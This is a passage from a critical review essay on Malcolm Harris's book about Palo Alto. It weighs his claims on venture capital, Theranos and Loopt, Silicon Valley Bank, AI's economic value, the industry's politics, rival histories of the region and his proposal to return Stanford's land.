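Harris uses Elizabeth Holmes as an example of someone investors backed for her potential, without any record. She dropped out of Stanford and raised $700 million for Theranos, a blood-testing company. Harris writes that investors saw "a bundle of pure potential" and that her inexperience made her more valuable, because no past performance set a limit on what she might do.

But Holmes fits the idea less well than she seems to. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors, whom she had misled about what her machines could already do. They thought they were buying some existing performance as well as promise. Marvin, by contrast, timed his colts before he sold them. Much of the $700 million also came from very rich families, such as the Waltons, and from the media owner Rupert Murdoch, so Theranos is a poor guide to how specialist venture firms choose investments.

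### What investors learned from the dot-com crash

Harris thinks the crash of internet stocks in 2000 taught investors to be less careful. In *The Silicon Valley Loop*, an essay quoted in the MetaFilter post *Hoover won* (2023), he states the lesson as "Go big fast, keep labor and fixed capital costs low, time your exit." In the book he points out that anyone the collapse of Pets.com scared away from technology missed out on a lot of money. He interprets the industry's recent layoffs similarly, telling Olunkwa that companies were showing stock market investors they could still fire thousands of people on demand.

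Speed and low labour costs describe Uber well, but "time your exit" is more doubtful as a general lesson. Not everyone can follow it, because somebody has to buy when an early investor sells. The founders of Amazon and Google made far larger fortunes by keeping much of their stock than they could have by selling out early. Amazon also spent heavily on warehouses, which are fixed capital.

Harris's example is Loopt, a location-sharing app that Sam Altman started after dropping out of Stanford in his second year. It was in the first group of companies at Y Combinator, a programme that gives very young start-ups money and advice. Sequoia led a $5 million investment, and in 2006 Y Combinator's founder, Paul Graham, called Loopt probably the most promising company he had funded. A competitor, Foursquare, overtook it. In 2012 Green Dot, which issues prepaid debit cards, bought Loopt for a little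 over $40 million, scrapped the app and put the team to work on banking software. Sequoia owned a large stake in both companies, and one industry observer described the deal as Sequoia taking care of its own.

Loopt had raised tens of millions of dollars, so its investors as a group got back a small multiple at best, far less than a fund needs from a successful investment. Altman did much better. Although his start-up had lost to a rival, Graham asked him to take over Y Combinator, where his job was to pick other people's start-ups. He did so in 2014 and went on to co-found OpenAI. Graham may have seen abilities in him that Loopt's results did not reflect. Altman's later career does not prove this, because running Y Combinator also gave him money and connections that another failed founder would not have had. Terman's letters of recommendation raise the same problem.

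Harris believes Silicon Valley keeps recovering from its crashes because the world's investors need it. He told WNYC that its role is to absorb huge amounts of capital "based on some story about the future". He cited the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 as evidence. Deposits from start-ups and their investors had tripled in two years, to $189 billion, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Customers then tried to withdraw $42 billion in one night.

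To Harris this meant that the Valley had more money than it could find uses for. That glut explains why the bank had so much to invest, but a simpler explanation for its failure is that it made a bad bet on interest rates. Harris accepted as much when he told The Real News Network that the bank was badly run. Within days, federal authorities guaranteed every deposit, including those above the insured limit. Harris admits that whether this was a bailout is debatable, since banks pay for the insurance scheme themselves. He was more struck that technology investors who had worked together to pass Proposition 22 could not do the same to save their own bank.

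### Harris on AI

Harris was dismissive of AI when the book came out. In early 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, he told Chen that he saw no great difference in economic value between AI and cryptocurrency, and that AI was "not actually useful for any real practical economic purpose". That May he told Olunkwa that large language models were predictive language software that people were presenting as magic. He wondered what Coca-Cola, which sells sugar water, could gain from a partnership with OpenAI.

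By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking in tens of billions of dollars a year from selling access to their models. Customers were finding uses for AI on a scale that Harris had ruled out.

Chen had made the better argument, suggesting that AI could do to writing and office work what machinery had done to manufacturing, by breaking up skilled jobs so that employers could get them done more cheaply. He mentioned that his sister, who worked in communications, could imagine losing her job to it. Harris dismissed this, though it closely resembles what he says in the book about every earlier technology. "Silicon Valley has always been about getting more from workers for less," he told The Real News Network in March 2023. That belief gave him good reason to expect AI to be useful, at least to employers.

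Harris's mistake about AI's usefulness doesn't affect his account of who pays and who gains, because high revenue can be divided in almost any way. In a 2025 interview with the climate outlet Drilled, he still described capitalism as a system in which one class produces value and another receives it. Some of AI's workforce seems to fit this description. People in Kenya do low-paid data labelling, while engineers in California hold stock. To show that workers as a whole are losing out, though, Harris would need figures on wages and profits in the businesses that use AI as well as in those that make it.

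Thompson pointed out in November 2025 that the government had financed the transcontinental railroads from the start, whereas some of the world's richest companies were paying for most AI data centres out of their own profits. Borrowing was already rising fast that autumn, and by June 2026 Fortune wrote that those profits had reassured investors "until recently". If a data centre built from profits earns less than its owners hoped, the shareholders bear the loss, but if a company borrowed to build it, lenders may bear some of the loss, as railroad bondholders did.

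## Does the Palo Alto System explain Silicon Valley?

Harris's thesis could mean that the horse farm's methods caused later practices in Silicon Valley, that the later practices only resemble them, or that both are examples of how capitalism works anywhere. The resemblance is easy to see in the treatment of gifted children and start-ups. To show a cause, Harris needs to identify people who carried the methods elsewhere and give some reason to think the later practices would not have appeared anyway. If Palo Alto is only an example of how capitalism works, it is less clear why it deserves a 700-page book.

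### A forerunner or a blueprint?

Burns calls the farm a "curious harbinger" of later trends and complains that Harris treats it as a blueprint. Harris even applies the name Palo Alto System to memos that William Shockley wrote during the Second World War, when he worked for Bell Labs on the other side of the country. Kamiya makes a similar complaint about the treatment of the computer pioneer Doug Engelbart, whom Harris compares to "an especially quick colt". By Harris's own account, the military made Engelbart into half of a radar apparatus, so the comparison doesn't connect his training to the farm.

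The best evidence that something spread from Palo Alto comes from the university. In 1909 its president, Jordan, and the head of civil engineering let a recent graduate use the high-voltage laboratory. According to the New Republic, this led to a long-range telegraphy company and helped make Stanford a centre of the radio industry. Backing a young man with an unproven business looks like betting on a colt. Lewis Terman's tests spread more widely. He helped design the intelligence tests that the US Army gave to more than a million and a half men during the First World War, and many schools and employers later adopted testing.

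The link between the farm and the university is weaker. Harris told Marsh and Pareene that Jordan recruited the teachers of bionomics from Indiana, and that Terman adapted his IQ test from a French one. He also said the farm based its method on German ideas about early childhood education. If so, people had applied the idea to children before Stanford tried it on horses, and Jordan could have learned it from other educators. A letter or lecture in which Jordan took the horses as his model would be much stronger evidence than a shared campus.

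Shockley made recruits to his semiconductor company take psychological tests, so the company seems a promising place to look for the System outside the university, but the firm that tested them was in New York. Gordon Moore later recalled that the firm had judged both him and Robert Noyce, with whom he later founded Intel, unsuited to management.

Venture capital is the part of Silicon Valley that looks most like the horse farm, but investors didn't need the farm to think of it. One of venture capital's first great successes came from Boston, where American Research and Development, a firm led by the Harvard professor Georges Doriot, put $70,000 into the computer maker Digital Equipment in 1957. By the early 1970s the stake was worth more than $350 million, about 5,000 times as much, which is close to the return Uber's first backers made. Californians later did more of this kind of investing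 than anyone else.

Harris can reasonably answer the objection that nobody at Stanford has heard of the System by saying that people inherit habits without knowing where they came from. He told The Stranger that Silicon Valley has little sense of its own history, and that Elizabeth Holmes modelled herself on Steve Jobs when Hewlett and Packard were the obvious comparison for a testing company. But if nobody remembers the source, we also can't as easily rule out that people came up with the same idea separately. The premises Harris expects Stanford people to recognise are "scalability", getting to market fast and disrupting existing systems. He told Hager that the farm never scaled as Leland Stanford had said it could.

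### Palo Alto and capitalism in general

The New Republic asks how the System differs from capitalism or empire, and whether Palo Alto produced today's culture of constant work or just illustrates it well. Its most challenging comparison is with what the historian Edward Baptist calls the "whipping-machine" of the cotton plantations. In Baptist's account, slaveholders weighed what each person picked, whipped those who fell short and kept raising the quota. Economists dispute how much of the rise in output came from torture and how much from better cotton plants, but they agree that planters kept such records decades before Stanford began timing his horses.

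Harris can be defended against the comparison with picking quotas, because a planter weighed cotton that people had already picked, while Marvin looked for signs of what a colt might do later. The same defence fails for the slave market, where buyers priced children by the work they might do and the children they might bear, so putting a price on the potential of the young was not new in 1876 either. The Palo Alto System is still distinctive in combining a very early trial, heavy investment in the few who pass it, and a sale before they have matured. But this combination leaves out the cheap labour that takes up much of Harris's history.

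Harris answers in The Stranger that one can find the whole system in any part of it. This accepts the objection, since it makes Palo Alto an example that St. Louis could replace. He says he studied Palo Alto anyway because it was the last link in the chain of world capitalism, but that is a claim about California as a whole. Gold, ships and banks had tied the state to world markets before Stanford bought his land and before the town of Palo Alto existed. Harris also counted Japan among the links when he spoke to Hager, so his reason would also justify studying Yokohama.

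Harris has a better case when he writes that if California is America's America, "then Palo Alto is America's America", a line quoted in The New York Review of Books. A doctor may learn most about a common disease from the most severe case. Silicon Valley's wealth is certainly extreme, which is reason enough to study it. But Harris would still have to explain what made it so extreme, and capitalism can't be the whole answer, because St. Louis had capitalism too.

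### Why would eugenics matter?

Ben Tarnoff, who reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books, admires it but thinks it is somewhat "at war with itself". In a footnote, he asks why people's ideas matter if people only act out impersonal forces. Harris devotes a lot of space to what Jordan, Terman and Shockley believed.

Tarnoff illustrates the problem with the Apple II. Steve Jobs secured a tax credit for giving the computers to California classrooms when many American companies were trying to cut taxes and wages. Harris writes that the economic forces of the 1970s produced the classroom Apple II "like a diamond". Tarnoff replies that companies can meet the demands of capitalism in several ways. Pressure on profits can explain why Apple wanted a tax break, but not why it sought one by giving computers to schools, which also put its machines in front of a generation of children.

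Harris could answer that ideas last when they are useful to people with money. Eugenics gave employers a respectable reason to pay some races less, so it did well in a state that depended on cheap labour. This is a sensible Marxist position, but if the economy produced the ideas, they can't also be what set Palo Alto apart. Harris told Hager that eugenics was strong throughout American universities and that he didn't want to "let Harvard off the hook". He thinks Stanford's leaders differed in making it a priority and in deliberately placing graduates in the most advanced industries. Placing graduates this way probably did shape the Valley, but a university could do it without its leaders believing anything about race.

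Tarnoff also notices that the System disappears from the book for long stretches and often seems "gestural, unearned" when it returns. Harris doesn't have to mention it in every chapter, but the long absences suggest that he could explain much of what happened in between without it.

### Trump Tower and the industry's politics

In December 2016 Peter Thiel, an investor and Stanford graduate, helped arrange a meeting at Trump Tower between the president-elect and the heads of the largest technology companies. Jeff Bezos, Tim Cook, Larry Page and Sheryl Sandberg were there. Harris calls the meeting "a culmination of the Palo Alto System". Tarnoff can't see why, since most of the guests didn't share Thiel's politics.

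Harris cited Herbert Hoover to explain his view to Marsh and Pareene. As commerce secretary and then as president, Hoover thought government should bring business owners together to settle matters themselves, which historians call the associative model. Harris says that after the Trump Tower meeting, the companies began applying for prime contracts with the Defense Department for the first time. This helps explain the meeting as a culmination of Hoover's methods, but not as an example of the Palo Alto System, because nobody there was selecting young talent the way the System selected colts.

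The meeting was also less of a turning point than Harris suggests. Amazon had won a $600 million cloud-computing contract from the CIA in 2013, under Barack Obama. Google left a Pentagon drone project in 2018 after employees protested. In 2022, under Joe Biden, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle to share cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion. The companies moved closer to the military under presidents of both parties. This supports Harris's view of the industry but makes the meeting less important.

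Tarnoff considers the absence of liberals part of the book's biggest weakness. He describes the Valley's owners as mostly centrist Democrats, and counts almost 250 people who moved between Google and the government in the Obama years. Harris traces a conservative line from Hoover through David Packard, who was Richard Nixon's deputy secretary of defense, to Thiel. Packard sat on the board of overseers of the Hoover Institution, Stanford's conservative think tank, and Thiel sits on it now. Harris told Marsh and Pareene he was surprised by how many technology executives backed George W. Bush in 2000.

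Events since Tarnoff's review have strengthened Harris's case. Elon Musk spent more than $250 million supporting Donald Trump and other Republicans in 2024, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz endorsed Trump that July. After the election, Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to the inauguration, as did Cook and Sam Altman personally. Bezos, Cook, Mark Zuckerberg and Google's Sundar Pichai sat near Trump as he took the oath. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump fund.

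Musk gave money to help Trump win, while the inauguration donors gave after he had won, as companies often do when they want a president to listen to them. Other rich founders, including LinkedIn's Reid Hoffman and Facebook's Dustin Moskovitz, gave heavily to Democrats in 2024, and so did many of the industry's employees. Tarnoff was right that Thiel didn't speak for the whole industry, but the gifts from Cook and from Bezos's Amazon show that executives could give Trump money without sharing Thiel's politics.

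An older survey helps reconcile the two views. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 technology founders and executives. Most were Democrats who favoured higher taxes on the rich, but they were hostile to regulation and wanted unions to have less influence. Such people would have supported Harris's account of labour better than another conservative does, because they show that an employer can vote for redistribution and still fight a union.

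### Boston had military money too

AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies at Berkeley, has the strongest rival explanation for the Valley's success. In *Regional Advantage* (1994) she compared it with Route 128, the highway around Boston where Digital Equipment and other computer makers were based. Both regions had a leading engineering university and had grown on Pentagon contracts. Both ran into trouble in the 1980s, when the Valley lost the memory chip market to Japan and smaller machines replaced Boston's minicomputers. The Valley recovered and Boston mostly didn't. Between 1975 and 1990 Silicon Valley added about 150,000 technology jobs, three times as many as Route 128.

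Saxenian attributed the difference to how companies dealt with each other. Boston's firms made most of their parts in-house, kept secrets and expected engineers to stay for life. In the Valley, engineers changed jobs often and discussed work with friends at rival companies, and firms bought parts from specialist suppliers, so when one firm failed, its people soon took their knowledge to others. The New York Review of Books quotes her describing this as a mix of "social solidarity and individualistic competition".

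Her comparison weakens the case that the System caused Silicon Valley's success. Boston had military money, venture capital, elite universities and, according to Harris, eugenics at Harvard. If those were enough, Route 128 should have done as well as Silicon Valley. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson later proposed a different cause, a California law dating from 1872 that makes most contracts barring employees from joining a competitor unenforceable. Massachusetts enforced such contracts. The California law predates the horse farm by four years and is unrelated to picking winners.

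Harris fills a gap in Saxenian's book. The engineers who gained from changing jobs were a minority of the workforce, and the networks she describes did little for the immigrant women on the assembly lines. Harris could add that a dense network of friends from the same university also helps keep other people out. His account would then explain who shared in the Valley's wealth, while hers explains why the Valley had more to share than Boston. But she compares only two regions, and Boston's companies may simply have bet on the wrong kind of computer.

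### Hippies and missiles

Another popular account starts with the counterculture of the 1960s. In *The Californian Ideology* (1995), Richard Barbrook and Andy Cameron argued that the Valley had joined the hippies' love of personal freedom to a faith in free markets. They also pointed out that people who held this faith ignored how much the region owed to public money. In *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006), the Stanford historian Fred Turner asked how the computer, which student protesters had hated as a symbol of bureaucracy, came to stand for personal liberation. He traced the change through Stewart Brand and his circle. Brand published the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools for people living in communes, then helped start an early online community, and his circle later shaped *Wired* magazine.

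Harris leaves Brand out. He told Marsh and Pareene that he had been prepared to write a version of this story but came to see it as "really just branding". Engineers who called themselves hippies were mostly building nuclear missiles, and in his view the missiles matter more than how the engineers saw themselves. In 48 Hills' *The ugly side of Silicon Valley* (2023), he said that the Cold War, not the Grateful Dead, was the most important thing in the world.

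He also objects that the story confuses hippies with the New Left, the radical student movement hostile to military computing. Beitler lists the attacks Harris describes, including bombings of computer centres in Wisconsin, Kansas, Boston and Fresno. In 1969 students occupied Stanford's Applied Electronics Laboratory for more than a week to protest against its work on radar jamming for the Vietnam War, and the university afterwards removed classified research from campus.

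This is a fair correction to the idea that "the sixties" invented the internet, but it doesn't apply to Turner. He separates the New Left from the communes as carefully as Harris does, and traces the communes' interest in technology partly to Cold War research laboratories. Branding can also have effects of its own, and may have helped the industry recruit idealistic programmers, sell home computers and persuade politicians to leave it alone.

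Harris also judges ideas by two standards. He sets aside what engineers thought about freedom because their work for the military mattered more, yet he treats Jordan's beliefs about heredity as central. By the first standard, eugenics should matter only where it changed whom Stanford admitted, hired or taught, as Terman's study shows it sometimes did. The counterculture should also be judged by whether it changed what people did.

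### The New York Times correction

Kamiya, writing in The New York Times, accused Harris of cherry-picking the ugliest stories in California's history and making every fact fit "a truth that is already known". Kamiya's original example was badly mistaken. He denied Harris's statement that artists of Japanese heritage "were banned from the state". Harris was writing about the sculptor Ruth Asawa, whom the government interned with her family during the Second World War and then excluded from California, so that she had to study elsewhere.

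Naureckas, Lichtenfels and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *NYT Book Review in Denial on Japanese Persecution in World War II*, written for the media watchdog FAIR, that the book's statement was true. The army began to exclude people of Japanese descent in March 1942, extended the ban to all of California that June and lifted it only in January 1945. Kamiya's counterexample, the painter Chiura Obata, regained his Berkeley professorship that same month. On 17 February the Times rewrote the passage without a note, and Harris complained on Twitter. The Times then published a formal correction, dated the same day, acknowledging that the book's statement is true.

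The correction clears Harris of the error but doesn't settle whether he chose his examples fairly. The rewritten review still faulted him for leaving out Obata, which is a small omission in a passage about exclusion. A more serious omission is Cesar Chavez, whose farmworkers' union helped win Californian field hands a legal right to union elections in 1975. Harris says in Cleveland Review of Books' *Palo Alto, Disinterred* that he chose the labour scholar Ernesto Galarza instead because Galarza better suited the structure of his story. CalMatters notes that the book also spends little time on California's attempts to reduce inequality, such as its reparations task force and guaranteed-income trials.

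Tim Redmond, the founder of 48 Hills, defends the book by saying that most of the claims Kamiya objects to are correct, including that capital dominates labour and that the system has always been racist. Even if Redmond is right, a reader who wants to know whether Californian capitalism can reform itself needs to see the attempts at reform that partly worked. Kamiya also complains that Harris never mentions the tens of millions who died under communist governments. That omission is relevant to what Harris would like to put in capitalism's place, but not to how Silicon Valley arose.

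### Returning Stanford's land

Harris ends the book by proposing that Stanford University give its land, more than 8,000 acres, to the Muwekma Ohlone, a tribe whose members descend from several Indigenous groups of the Bay Area. The federal government doesn't recognise the tribe, but Stanford does, and in 1989 the university agreed to return hundreds of Ohlone skeletons for reburial. Stanford's founders forbade the university to part with its land. Harris told Cleveland Review of Books that the trustees had already made one exception, for a federal veterans' hospital, and that about ten people could make another by signing a piece of paper.

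The Nation's reviewer supports the idea, arguing that the powerful have often remade the world through bold action and their opponents might as well try. Burns finds it sentimental, particularly since Harris admits that he doesn't expect the trustees to agree. Harris answers that he is daring the trustees to do it. If such a small and easy reform is impossible, he says, the problem must be "forces, not men".

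A refusal would prove less than that, because the trustees of almost any institution would hesitate to give away its land, whatever the economic system. Stanford's trustees also have legal duties to the university, and California's attorney general oversees charities, so their signatures might not be enough. Harris asks readers to assume that the courts would set the founders' ban aside. An acceptance would be more awkward for him, since it would show that ten people could hand over some of the most valuable land in the capitalist world because they thought it was right.

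The moral case for returning the land rests on who lived there and how they lost it, so it would be just as strong without the Palo Alto System. Harris's history of the killing and dispossession in California supports that case directly, but his theory of capital makes the outcome of returning the land harder to predict. Technology companies rent offices on Stanford University's land, and a new owner would also be tempted to collect the rent. For that reason, Harris wants the transfer to be non-commercial, with the land used to try out other ways of producing and living.

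*Heart of Darkness*, a sympathetic review in Dispatches, calls this vision moving but notes that California has dozens of distinct tribal communities with different relationships to their land. It is up to the Muwekma Ohlone to say what they would do with a research park, and Harris told Cleveland Review of Books that he wouldn't presume to tell their version of the story.
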